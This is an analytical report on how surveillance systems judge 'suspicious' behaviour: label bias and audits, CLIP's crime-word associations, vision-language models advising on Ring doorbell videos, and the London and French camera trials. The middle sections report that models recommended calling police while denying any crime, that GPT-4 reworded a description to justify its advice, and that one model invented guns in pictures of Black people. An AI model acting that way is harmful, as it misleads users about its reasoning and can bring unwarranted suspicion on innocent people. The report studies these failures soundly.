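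The effect of an emotion error on the score would depend partly on whether the system also detects a weapon. Yadav and Kumar found that the predicted risk rises sharply when suspicious emotions and a weapon appear together. If the network mistook neutral expressions for anger more often on Black faces, those errors could raise the score most in scenes with an armed guard, or with a phone that the system misidentified as a gun.

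The emotion input may also be of little use. It accounts for an estimated 5% to 19% of the influence on the score, depending on the method of analysis. Yadav and Kumar report that leaving out any one type of input, such as facial cues, reduced R² by only 1.8%. A developer could therefore probably remove emotion recognition, and its errors, and match the experts' scores almost as closely, but any bias in those scores would remain.

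### Why a test against the labels can miss the skew

Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmless clips of people from group A and 10,000 from group B. Annotators wrongly mark 4% of group A's clips as suspicious and 8% of group B's. The developer then trains a classifier that reproduces every label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless clips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clips wrongly labelled suspicious | 400 | 800 |
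| Alerts from the classifier | 400 | 800 |
| False alarms when scored against the labels | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms when scored against what happened | 400 | 800 |

Against the labels, the classifier looks perfect and treats both groups equally. Someone who knew what happened in each clip would find that every alert was false and that group B had twice as many. The two tests measure different probabilities:

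measured rate = P(alert | labelled harmless)

actual rate = P(alert | harmless)

The classifier's measured error rate is zero for both groups because its labels always match the annotators'. Its actual error rates are 4% and 8%, the same as the annotators'.

This kind of test can lead a developer to choose the worse classifier. Suppose a second version corrects half of the mistakes on group B, so that it raises 400 false alarms on each group. The test would count the 400 corrected clips as missed cases of suspicious behaviour, so a developer who chose the version with the higher accuracy score would reject the fairer one.

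Comparing alert counts would show a difference between the groups, but not its cause. If 400 of group B's clips had shown real break-ins and the annotators had made only 400 mistakes, the classifier would still have raised 800 alerts on that group. A developer who trusted the labels would conclude that people in group B behaved suspiciously twice as often.

An audit needs evidence that did not come from the original annotators. For an alleged theft, the resident might confirm that a courier was collecting a return. The audit must also include clips that raised no alert, because the false alarm rate depends on how many harmless people the system correctly ignored. An auditor would need to check about 550 harmless clips from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 4% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

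Nobody can confirm suspiciousness in this way, but an auditor can test for unequal treatment by keeping the behaviour constant and changing the person, as Duncan did with the shove. Actors from different groups could wait at the same door for the same time, in similar clothes and light. If the system flagged one group more often, the auditor would have evidence of bias without having to decide how suspicious waiting is. Equal alert rates would be less conclusive, since the system could be equally wrong about everyone, and a few staged scenes might miss situations where the bias appears.

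### What the datasets record

Few surveillance datasets contain the information needed for such an audit. Yadav and Kumar's overview of USE50k lists the number of faces, the resolution, the lighting and the type of place, but not the race, age or gender of the people shown. Descriptions of the USE50k and UCF-Crime annotators mention their expertise but not their demographics. MediaEval's organisers at least recorded which annotators had children.

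The Ring clips that Jain and colleagues assembled are an exception, because annotators recorded each person's apparent gender and skin tone. When the researchers tested general-purpose language models on the clips, the models recommended calling the police about crime-free clips from white and minority neighbourhoods at similar rates. That comparison does not measure the errors of classifiers trained on labels such as "suspicious". No study appears to have compared false alarm rates by race for a classifier trained on UCF-Crime, ShanghaiTech or USE50k, using a reference independent of the dataset's labels.

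The size of the skew in video labels is therefore unknown, as is how much each of the four points of entry contributes. Most of the evidence comes from neighbourhood posts, tweets, photographs and laboratory scenes. Adding demographic labels to existing footage would help, but those labels would also be uncertain. Jain and colleagues left out clips in which annotators could not identify the person's skin tone or gender. They needed a third annotator for 40% of their videos because the first two disagreed on at least one question about the person, the activity or the time of day.

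## When a general-purpose model supplies the judgement

The classifiers described so far learned what "suspicious" or "violent" meant from clips that somebody had chosen or labelled for the purpose. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, makes that step unnecessary. A shop owner can type "suspicious person" and get an answer without collecting clips, hiring annotators or writing a definition. The answer still depends on a meaning of the phrase that the model learned from pictures and text during training, but the owner cannot look that meaning up.

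### How CLIP matches a picture to a phrase

The process is easiest to follow in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They found the images by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, drawn largely from Wikipedia.

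CLIP contains two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, v. Their cosine similarity,

c = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The networks trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each adjustment raised the similarity between an image and its own text and lowered its similarity to the other 32,767 texts in the batch.

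To build a classifier, a user writes one phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a suspicious person". CLIP compares a new picture with every phrase and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(100cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100cₖ)

The factor of 100 magnifies small differences. Suppose that a picture of someone at a front door has these similarities to three phrases:

| Phrase: "a photo of a..." | Similarity | Share with two phrases | Share with three phrases |
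|---|---|---|---|
| visitor | 0.24 | 12% | 2% |
| suspicious person | 0.26 | 88% | 12% |
| courier | 0.28 | not offered | 87% |

Adding "courier" to the list cuts the share for "suspicious person" from 88% to 12%, although neither the picture nor that phrase has changed. The share measures only how well a phrase fits compared with the others on the list, so if every phrase is an accusation, the model will label the picture with one.

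Radford and colleagues see an advantage in using text from the internet, because annotators don't have to vote on a correct label. The people who wrote the captions were in effect the annotators, but nobody had asked them to decide whether a label fit the picture. Someone who captions a picture "suspicious man on my porch" probably wants to warn the neighbours, and people rarely write captions to say that someone is not suspicious.

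There is some evidence that CLIP's associations follow its training captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined 59 crime words in a public collection of captioned images. Almost all appeared more often in captions associated with men, and CLIP also matched almost all of them more closely to images of men. The one exception was "felony".

Another association may come from police material. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), researchers drew a circle around a person in an ordinary photograph, and CLIP's scores for "missing person" and "suspected murderer" tended to rise. They suspect that the training data included missing-person reports and police footage with a person marked. Many surveillance systems draw boxes rather than circles around the people they detect, so a developer should check whether boxes have the same effect before passing marked images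 to such a model.

### Crime labels on faces

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI tested how CLIP would apply crime-related words to people. They gave it 10,000 photographs of faces and 21 possible labels: 14 that named a race and gender, "animal", the names of three apes, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Every crime-related label it applied was a mistake, because a face is not evidence of a crime.

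CLIP gave one of the three crime-related labels to 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female ones. It also gave them to about 18% of people aged 20 or under and about 12% of those between 20 and 60. The researchers then added the label "child". Among people aged 10 to 19, the share with a crime-related or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while among people in their thirties it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. Many of the young faces had apparently received an insulting label because no other label on the list suited them better.

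Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, adapted the test to measure the effect of training on more data. They compared 14 publicly available versions of CLIP, some trained on 400 million image-text pairs and others on 2 billion. Their photographs showed 597 people with neutral expressions in identical grey T-shirts. They kept OpenAI's seven crime-related and animal labels but replaced the race and gender labels with a single alternative, "human being".

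In the larger models, moving to the bigger dataset increased the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it reduced that probability by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. The effect of more data therefore differed between the smaller and larger models, though the result for larger models comes from a single design, ViT-L/14.

The two tests also ranked racial groups differently.

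| Group | OpenAI's test: any crime-related label | Birhane and colleagues' larger models: "criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 77% |
| White | 24.9% | 61% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 71% |
| Asian | 1.3% (East), 4.4% (Southeast) | 28% |

White faces were matched with crime words at the highest rate in OpenAI's test, and Black faces were in the later one. The photographs and models differed, but the competing labels may explain much of the reversal. In OpenAI's test, a Black man's face could match a label that named his race and gender. Caption writers seldom mention that someone is white, so the equivalent label may have matched white faces less strongly, leaving more of them to match crime words. The only harmless label in the later test was "human being", an odd caption for a portrait, which would help explain why the rates were so high for everyone.

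Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels could easily reverse their results, so neither set of percentages is a stable measure of how strongly CLIP associates a group with criminality. This instability is a problem for a shop owner who types in a list of categories, because an apparently harmless choice of wording can decide which customers the system flags.

### Two questions about the same Ring videos

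Later vision-language models answer in sentences, so a user can ask them what to do. Jain and colleagues tested three of the most capable models of early 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 928 videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared on Ring's Neighbors app in 2019. Each video showed one person and lasted less than a minute.

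Human annotators first sorted the videos by activity, adding a third annotator when the first two disagreed. Just over 39% of the videos showed a theft or an attempted or successful break-in, which the researchers counted as crimes. The rest showed people who waited at the door, talked to the resident, or left immediately.

The researchers gave each model up to ten still frames per video. They told it that the frames showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" They asked for a yes or no, followed by a reason. Each model answered each question three times per video.

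| Share of responses that began with "yes" | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Call the police: all videos | 20.3% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Call the police: videos with a crime | 38.9% | 57.9% | 46.6% |
| Call the police: videos without a crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The models almost never identified a crime, even when the annotators had seen one, yet they often recommended calling the police. Jain and colleagues call this "norm inconsistency". The models were harsher when they gave a verdict, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues' annotators were more lenient.

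An observer could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second about many of these videos without contradiction. Someone who puts the probability of a crime at 30% should say that a crime is probably not happening. By the earlier calculation, they should still advise a call if a missed burglary is four times as bad as a needless call.

But such an observer would recommend calling the police more often as the evidence of a crime got stronger. The response counts for each activity show that two of the models did not do this reliably.

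| Advised calling the police when the person... | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| waited at the door | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| came to the door and left at once or ran away | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| talked to the resident | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| stole something | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| broke into a vehicle, or tried to | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| broke into the home, or tried to | 78% | 57% | 59% |

Claude recommended calling the police slightly more often for people who waited at the door than for people who stole something. Gemini recommended it more often for people who left promptly than for thieves or home burglars. GPT-4's recommendations matched the seriousness of the activity much better, though its 78% rate for home break-ins is based on only 23 answers.

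The low crime figures also suggest that the models' answers to the first question did not reliably describe what was in the frames. Gemini gave an ambiguous answer about 90% of the time. Of GPT-4's 699 answers about videos with an annotated crime, 689 were "no". Some of these crimes may have been hard to see in ten stills, or the companies may have trained their models to avoid accusing people. Either way, a householder could not use a model's answer about crime to check its advice about the police.

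GPT-4's description of the man in the doorbell clip discussed earlier changed with the question. Asked about a crime, the model described him as "simply standing near the door" with some papers. Asked about the police, it described him as "suspiciously lingering around the entrance" and looking through what seemed to be someone else's mail. The second description reads like a justification for the advice. Treating a model's stated reasons as independent evidence for its verdict is therefore risky, since the question may have shaped both.

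#### Differences between models and neighbourhoods

GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer on 30.4% of the videos, Gemini and Claude on 65.4%, and GPT-4 and Claude on 76.8%. These figures overstate the conflict over whether to call, because they count an ambiguous answer as different from both "yes" and "no", and Claude was ambiguous in 1,230 of its 2,784 responses. Each model was much more consistent with itself. Repeating the same question changed GPT-4's answer on 0.8% of videos, Claude's on 5.4% and Gemini's on 9.9%. A company that tested one model by running it twice could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

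Jain and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor influenced the advice, holding the others constant. Night-time raised the chance of a "yes" by between 33 and 48 percentage points across the three models. Darker skin did not raise that chance for any model, and it lowered the chance by about 6 points for Gemini, partly because Gemini gave more ambiguous answers about darker-skinned people.

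The neighbourhood mattered even though the prompt did not mention it. According to the regression, GPT-4 would answer "yes" about 16 percentage points less often for an area with 80% white residents than for an otherwise similar area with 30%, and Gemini about 8 points less often. The effect for Claude was smaller and not statistically significant. The models may have reacted to houses, gardens or streets. GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often when the neighbourhood was mostly white, and Gemini used the phrase "casing the property" more often when it was not.

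This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two questions. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 64.7% of the time in majority-white areas and 51.8% elsewhere, the opposite of the regression's overall pattern. The factors in the regressions also explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in each model's advice. Clothing, facial expressions and objects in the frame could account for some of the rest.

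The GPT-4 figures are also limited because the model refused to answer the police question 2,246 times out of 2,784, leaving about 540 responses to 257 videos. It refused somewhat more often when a video showed a crime. The prompts may also have encouraged suspicion, because they called the person "unfamiliar" and gave no information about expected deliveries or guests. A longer prompt might have produced different advice.

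The researchers also did not ask any people whether they would call the police. Gemini and Claude recommended calling for around 40% of harmless visits. The researchers thought it unlikely that residents would call that often, but left the comparison to future work. The study therefore shows that the models' advice was poorly related to what happened in the videos, but not that a neighbour's advice would have been better.

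### Captions that invent a weapon

A householder who distrusts a model's verdict could instead ask it just to describe the picture, since other people can check a description. But vision-language models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture.

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to make 50 sets of four pictures. The pictures in each set were nearly identical except for the person, who was a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Ten sets showed situations that someone could mistake for a crime, such as a person opening a window, who might be a burglar or the homeowner.

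When the researchers made four models choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation, the choices did not differ significantly between Black and white people. The researchers then asked the models to describe the pictures and make up stories about them. For two of the ten situations, a person with a baseball bat and a person in a ski mask, the model mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun in pictures of Black people that contained no gun. All four models associated a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with crime, but none did so for a white woman in the same clothes.

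The invented guns come from only one model and two situations, with artificial pictures and tasks that included storytelling. Another model, miniGPT-4, erred in the other direction, describing only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal. Jain and colleagues cite the work as showing that models are more likely to invent weapons in captions for Black men, which is a broader claim than this evidence supports. The work is more useful as a lesson for testing. A multiple-choice question about crime did not reveal a difference that appeared as soon as the models could write freely, so a developer whose product writes captions should test the captions.

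### Tests of newer models

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models on home-camera footage. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the camera company Wyze, collected 1,203 clips of events such as break-ins, falls, children at play and bears in back gardens. Annotators labelled each clip "normal" or "abnormal" using a detailed list of events. When they disagreed because a clip lacked context, they labelled it "vague abnormal". When scoring the models, the researchers counted these clips as abnormal, so a model that called one normal was marked wrong.

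With no definition in the prompt, the models applied very different standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81% of the abnormal clips but, judging from its precision and accuracy, also flagged about 42% of the normal ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 26% and flagged about 6% of the normal ones. When the prompt included a definition and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the five commercial models were closer together, each catching between 60% and 80% of the abnormal clips.

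Some of the labels counted as model errors were debatable judgements about what a household should worry about. Gemini 1.5 Pro first labelled a clip of a cat alone outdoors as normal. The researchers scored that as a mistake because their list treats an unattended pet as a risk, though many cat owners would also consider the clip normal.

Smaller models matter too, because a police force or camera company can run them on its own computers. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and a Dutch police AI laboratory tested four of them in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote a description of a video, and a separate text classifier then chose the label that followed most closely from the description. On a set of real videos with and without fights, accuracy ranged from 82% to 86% and the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 24.5%.

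Blurring people's faces to protect their privacy raised the false alarm rate for all four models, in one case from 20.5% to 31%. Benschop and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They concluded that the models were promising for simple tasks such as detecting fights but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

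*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) uses small models for a more limited task. The system asks a model about one frame per second of UCF-Crime video, and a "yes" only selects the frame for a human investigator. The most reliable of the four models flagged at least one frame in more than 66% of the videos and reduced review time by more than 85%. An investigator who looked only at flagged frames would see nothing from the remaining videos, which could be almost a third of the collection.

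The system's question has three versions. The "easy" version is whether the model sees an act of fighting. The "medium" version is whether the frame shows something that "could be interpreted as" fighting, and the "hard" version is whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that it shows fighting-like behaviour or its consequences. The researchers describe these as increasing levels of complexity, but the changes in wording also change what counts as a correct answer. For a frame of two people hugging roughly, the correct answer could be "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model has made a mistake when its answers differ between versions.

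A more recent commercial model is also sensitive to wording. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) gave models racial and ethnic personas and asked them whether images of cities looked unsafe. With a Black or African American persona, GPT-5.1 labelled identical images unsafe 10.4 percentage points more often than with a neutral prompt, and the smaller model Qwen did so 22.4 points more often. Gemini's rate fell by 2.2 points. People from different groups may feel unsafe in different places, so some change could be accurate, but its size and even its direction varied between models.

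These results show that general-purpose models still differ over where to draw the line, and that a prompt can change where a model draws it. They do not show whether a current model would say no crime was happening and still recommend calling the police. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses GPT-4's answers about the doorbell clip as its example of norm inconsistency. No published study appears to have asked the leading models of 2026 both of Jain and colleagues' questions. Repeating the experiment would be fairly cheap, and asking a group of residents the same two questions would provide the missing human comparison.

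### Home cameras that write their own alerts

Camera companies have also brought such descriptions into homes. Ring's alerts used to report only motion. CNY News' *Ring Cameras Now Describe What They See, Not Just That Motion Happened* gives examples of the new alerts, including "Two dogs are sniffing the deck carpet". According to Prospero (2026), in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*, Apple has added more descriptive alerts to its home-camera service, which puts it on a par with Ring and Google.

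A householder who gets an alert about dogs on a deck can decide whether anything is wrong, but the verb in an alert about a person can already imply that something is. In the Ring study, Claude described one person as "lurking" outside a house at night, when "standing" would have conveyed the same position without the accusation. A company that wants descriptive alerts could test for this by showing its model the same action by day and by night, or by different people, and comparing the verbs.

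Cameras from Arlo, another camera company, now go beyond description to recognise break-ins and fires, Morgan (2026) reports in *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*. A fire is usually visible, but even a better model could not reliably tell a burglar from a resident with the wrong key unless the householder had told it who lives there.

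## What happened when stations and cities replaced the category with measurable events

An operator can also drop the word "suspicious" and set its cameras to report events defined by location, duration or number, such as a person on the tracks or someone sitting on a bench for ten minutes. A London Underground station tried this in 2022, and four French operators did the same in 2024. All of them counted at least some of their alerts, so we can see how much judgement the event lists removed and how much they left to the people who responded.

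### Eleven uses at Willesden Green

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, used image-analysis software connected to the cameras at Willesden Green, a local station on the Jubilee line. When the software detected a listed event, it sent an alert to the station's supervisors, who decided what to do. The alert included pictures of the scene in which the software had blurred people's faces.

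According to *Smart Stations*, TfL's review of the trial, the team started with 77 possible uses, rated 33 of them as high or medium priority, and settled on 11 after talking to station staff and specialists. The 11 uses covered 30 triggers, most of them things a second person could check on the recording, such as a wheelchair or someone jumping over a closed ticket gate.

The team set time limits for staying in one place. Loitering meant staying in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes or in a "safeguarding area" for more than 10. Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes also triggered an alert, as did standing over the platform's yellow line for more than 30 seconds.

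TfL listed these triggers under safeguarding rather than crime, and some of the limits reflected how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network. A passenger just waiting for a friend could still set one off, but the supervisor looking at the picture would be checking on her welfare rather than suspecting her of theft.

| Trigger | Alerts during the trial |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 |
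| Entering a closed area | Just over 7,000 |
| Over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| On a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bike or e-scooter | 644 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area for more than 10 minutes | 433 |
| Unattended item | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchair | 59 |
| Loitering in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes | 20 |
| Weapon | 6 |

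The system produced more than 44,000 alerts. About 19,000 of them, roughly 55 a day, went to supervisors in real time, and TfL kept the rest for analysis.

These counts include staged incidents, so they don't show how often passengers did any of these things. Before launching each trigger, the team acted out the event in the station, often many times, to train and test the software. For weapon detection, a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete around the station outside opening hours. Nobody reported a real weapon during the trial, so all six weapon alerts may have been tests or false alarms.

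### Raised arms in place of aggression

The team wanted to detect acts of aggression but did not have enough training data, so it changed the trigger to "arms raised", which TfL describes as common behaviour linked to aggression.

A raised arm is an unreliable proxy for aggression. In *Test tube*, a magazine article about the trial, O'Malley reports that some alerts were false because people had simply put their arms in the air. The proxy can also miss real threats, since a person can threaten someone while keeping both hands in their pockets. O'Malley gives raising the hands in surrender as an example of what the software was looking for, so the person who triggers an "aggression" alert may be the victim.

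Staff who felt threatened and could not reach a radio could also use the trigger, raising both arms to alert the supervisor. For this purpose, the gesture does not have to be a good sign of aggression, because the staff have agreed on what it means. Passengers who stretch would still set it off, but a supervisor could check the picture to see whether the person was a colleague.

The trial did not really test either use. Staff reported no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so none of the 66 alerts can have been triggered by a reported attack on staff. Some may have been triggered by passengers being aggressive to one another. Without any reported attacks on staff, the trial provides no evidence about how many the trigger would miss.

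### Children at the ticket gates

The software counted tailgating, which means following another passenger through a ticket gate before it closes, as fare evasion. The team soon noticed a surge of tailgating alerts when children travel to and from school. The software had correctly detected two people passing through a gate together, but they were parents and children.

The team marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. This added a second proxy, height as a stand-in for age, so the software could still flag a tall child and miss a very short adult who tailgated.

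The team also watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed, and used those examples to improve the software. Alerts then rose sharply, and anyone who saw only the monthly totals might have concluded that more passengers were dodging fares.

Fare evasion was the most heavily used trigger, but TfL agreed with the unions not to send these alerts to station staff, because confronting people could lead to violence. One of the trial's founding principles was that the software would blur all faces. Less than a year later, in the second half of the trial, TfL stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders so that inspectors could look for repeat offenders. The process also required station staff to report the people they saw, but they submitted too few reports to build a case against anyone.

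### What the supervisors found useful

Supervisors could mark an alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. They acknowledged over 60% of the alerts they received, and TfL reports that only 1% were invalid.

That 1% is not a reliable false alarm rate. Using the system was voluntary, and some supervisors answered alerts hours or days later, until the team set the software to acknowledge them automatically after an hour. The figure is also hard to reconcile with TfL's account of the bike and e-scooter trigger, which could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter and produced so many false alerts that the team switched it off. If just a third of the 644 bike and scooter alerts were false, they would exceed 190, which is 1% of 19,000.

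The totals also do not show how many valid alerts needed action, which would have been the most useful figure. Several examples suggest that many did not. The litter detector was very accurate, but its reports of newspapers and paper cups annoyed staff so much that the team turned it off. One of the closed areas produced an alert whenever a driver walked through it after emptying a train, so the team removed that gate from the list. Night-shift supervisors asked for every trigger except "person on track" to be silenced after closing time, because they already knew who was in the station.

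Staff found the remaining warnings about closed areas extremely useful. More than 300 yellow-line alerts, about one in seven, led a supervisor to make an announcement asking people to stand behind the line. The system also detected passengers who had fallen and needed help. Willesden Green has no lift, so an alert about a wheelchair gave staff a chance to reach the passenger before he or she got to the stairs.

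Some supervisors used the system on every shift, others worked at the station too rarely to remember their passwords, and a small group did not want to use it. Supervisors acknowledged a smaller share of alerts towards the end of the trial.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Rare incidents lower precision at a station just as they did in the earlier example of 100,000 clips. Suppose that 25,000 passengers use a station in a day, roughly the number of entries and exits at Willesden Green before the pandemic. Suppose also that five of them are involved in a real incident, and that the software detects 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

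| | Real incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 250 | 254.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 24,745 | 24,745.5 |
| Total | 5 | 24,995 | 25,000 |

The supervisor gets about 250 false alarms a day and four or five correct alerts. In general,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of passengers involved in an incident, r is the share of incidents that the software detects, and f is the share of other passengers it wrongly flags. Here b is 0.0002, r is 0.9 and f is 0.01, which gives a precision of about 1.8%.

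Detecting every incident would barely improve precision, which would still be just under 2%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could flag at most about one in every 5,500 harmless passengers.

The usual remedy is to raise the threshold for an alert. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but also cut detection to 60%, the supervisor would get 25 false alarms and three correct alerts a day, a precision of about 11%. The system would also miss two incidents a day instead of one every two days.

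Precision also rises if the event is more common. Suppose the same software, with its original error rates, looks for people who step over the yellow line, and 500 passengers a day do so. It would raise 450 correct alerts and 245 false ones, so 65% would be correct. Precision rises here only because a frequent, usually harmless event has replaced a rare, serious one, which often happens when a developer swaps "threatening" for something measurable. Most of the alerts are then correct, but someone still has to find the few serious ones.

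### The eight events in France

Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, several French cities had bought software for analysing security footage, though it was unclear whether they could legally use it. In 2022 France's data-protection authority warned that automatic detection of "suspicious" behaviour would change the nature of surveillance, and that only a specific law could permit it. In 2023 Parliament passed a law allowing software to detect "predetermined events" at large sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings and on the transport serving them. A government decree then listed eight such events.

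The CNIL, France's data protection authority, explains that authorised staff had to check every alert before anyone acted on it, and that the law excluded facial recognition. The software also could not analyse emotions or behaviour in general, so an operator who thought a passenger looked nervous could not use it to find others who looked nervous.

Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is the official assessment of a trial of image-analysis software, written by a committee of independent members and representatives of the software's users. The four participating organisations were the Paris police, the national rail operator SNCF, the Paris transit operator RATP, and the city of Cannes. They used the software during about 30 events, in some 70 places and on around 800 cameras.

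The decree describes its eight events in short phrases, several of which still contain a judgement, such as "too high a density of people" or the presence of a person in a "sensitive" area. The users had to turn each phrase into settings. They drew the outline of a forbidden area on each camera's picture. For density, they often chose a high limit, such as a group of more than 10 people with more than 5 per square metre. For an abandoned object, the software might raise an alert when nobody had been near a suitcase for a minute, even if the owner was standing just outside the picture.

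| Event | How well the software detected it | Examples of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area | Satisfactory | A person on the platform whose head and chest overlapped the track in the picture |
| Going against the direction of traffic | Satisfactory | The software for a marathon in Cannes had the direction reversed |
| Too high a density of people | Satisfactory | Miscounting people who stood very close together |
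| Crowd movement | Uncertain, with very few alerts | People walking the same way without hurrying |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | Benches, bins, puddles and shadows |
| Weapon | Uneven, tested only in Cannes | An outstretched arm, a shoulder strap, someone scratching their nose |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | In Cannes, the pavement |
| Start of a fire | Very poor | Headlights, illuminated signs, sunrise on a fountain |

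The software did best on events the user could define by drawing a line or an arrow on the picture, and worst on events that look alike but have different causes. Someone who has fallen can be in exactly the same position as someone who chose to lie down, but the decree covers only the person who fell.

### Correct alerts and relevant alerts

When a maintenance worker walks along the tracks, the software reports a person in a prohibited area. The Comité d'évaluation treats this as a correct detection, because the software did what its settings required. But the worker has permission to be there, so the alert is no use to the operator. The committee calls it an "operational" false positive, as distinct from a "technical" one, such as mistaking a bench for a suitcase.

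During the Olympics, SNCF's software for detecting abandoned objects raised 270 alerts, of which 168 were technical errors. It mistook station furniture for an abandoned object in 94 of these and reacted to reflections, puddles or light in another 35. The other 102 alerts were correct detections, but 81 of them were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant.

SNCF needed another definition to decide which objects were relevant. It counted an object if its contents were hidden or if it was dangerous in itself, so a closed bag, an opaque bin liner or a gas cylinder was relevant, while a bucket or a broom was not. This rule is much closer than the decree's wording to what most people mean by a "suspicious package". The software could not apply the rule, so a person did so after the alert.

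RATP recorded the same distinction for three types of event during the Olympics.

| | Alerts | Correct | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 (7.8%) |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| RATP, intrusions | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The last column does not compare the two operators fairly, because SNCF judged relevance by the kind of object, whereas RATP's figures match the number of cases its staff passed to the security control room.

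The share of alerts that are relevant is the product of two other shares:

P(relevant) = P(correct) × P(relevant, given that it is correct).

For RATP's intrusion alerts, this is 0.79 × 0.009, or about 0.7%. Better software can raise only the first number. If RATP's detector had made no technical errors, 11 of its 1,222 alerts would have been relevant, or still only 0.9%. To improve on that, the operator would have to change which events trigger alerts, for example by switching alerts off while maintenance crews are working.

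Relevance also depends on the staff already in the station. RATP attributes its low numbers to the many staff on duty during the Games, who could spot and handle problems without the control room's help. The Paris police had a similar experience. During the Paralympics their software produced 431 detections, 55 of which led the control room to act. Yet across the experiment the Comité d'évaluation counted only one police intervention in response to an event that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, when someone entered a closed area beside the rowing course at Vaires-sur-Marne, a large site with no permanent patrols. SNCF had seven interventions, nearly all for intrusions, and RATP had a few.

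The committee argues that interventions are too narrow a measure, because an alert can be useful if it prompts an operator to check something and rule it out. This is a fair point for abandoned bags. SNCF cordons off about 14,000 objects in an average year, and a quick look at the recording could show that a bag's owner is sitting next to it. But the experiment did not measure how many cordons such checks avoided.

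An alert could also lead to a penalty for the person detected. In one case, SNCF's software detected someone in a railway tunnel, an operator confirmed it on the live picture, and security officers issued a penalty. The official record names the operator but not the software. This is consistent with the rule that a person must make the decision, but someone contesting the penalty would not learn from the record why the operator had been watching that camera.

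### Fewer alarms and unknown misses

Cannes first used the software at its film festival, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms over 13 days, an average of about two a minute, day and night. One municipal police officer at a time was on duty to deal with them, and the officers processed 25,639. None of those required an officer to go to the spot, and the people whom the software found in restricted areas were all security guards.

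For later events, the city chose its cameras more carefully and raised the thresholds, and the officers found the results more useful. At the Christmas market, police went to the funfair after a weapon alert and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall. That alert was the only one in any of the city's tests that led to an in-person check.

Other users set high thresholds from the start. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it got no such alerts during the Olympics. SNCF got only five density alerts during the Olympics and reports that all of them were correct. In Cannes, the density limit was high enough that there were no alerts at the festival.

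These settings saved the operators time, but they make it impossible to tell from the alerts alone whether the software works. When there is no alert, the crowd may be calm or the software may have missed a dangerous one. To find out, someone has to look for events that produced no alert, and the Comité d'évaluation reports that the users rarely did. SNCF compared its alerts with incident reports but found no incident of the right type on the cameras in question. The committee also asked the police whether any patrols besides the two that the software detected had crossed the closed area at Vaires-sur-Marne. The police checked and found none, which is reassuring but covers only two patrols on one day.

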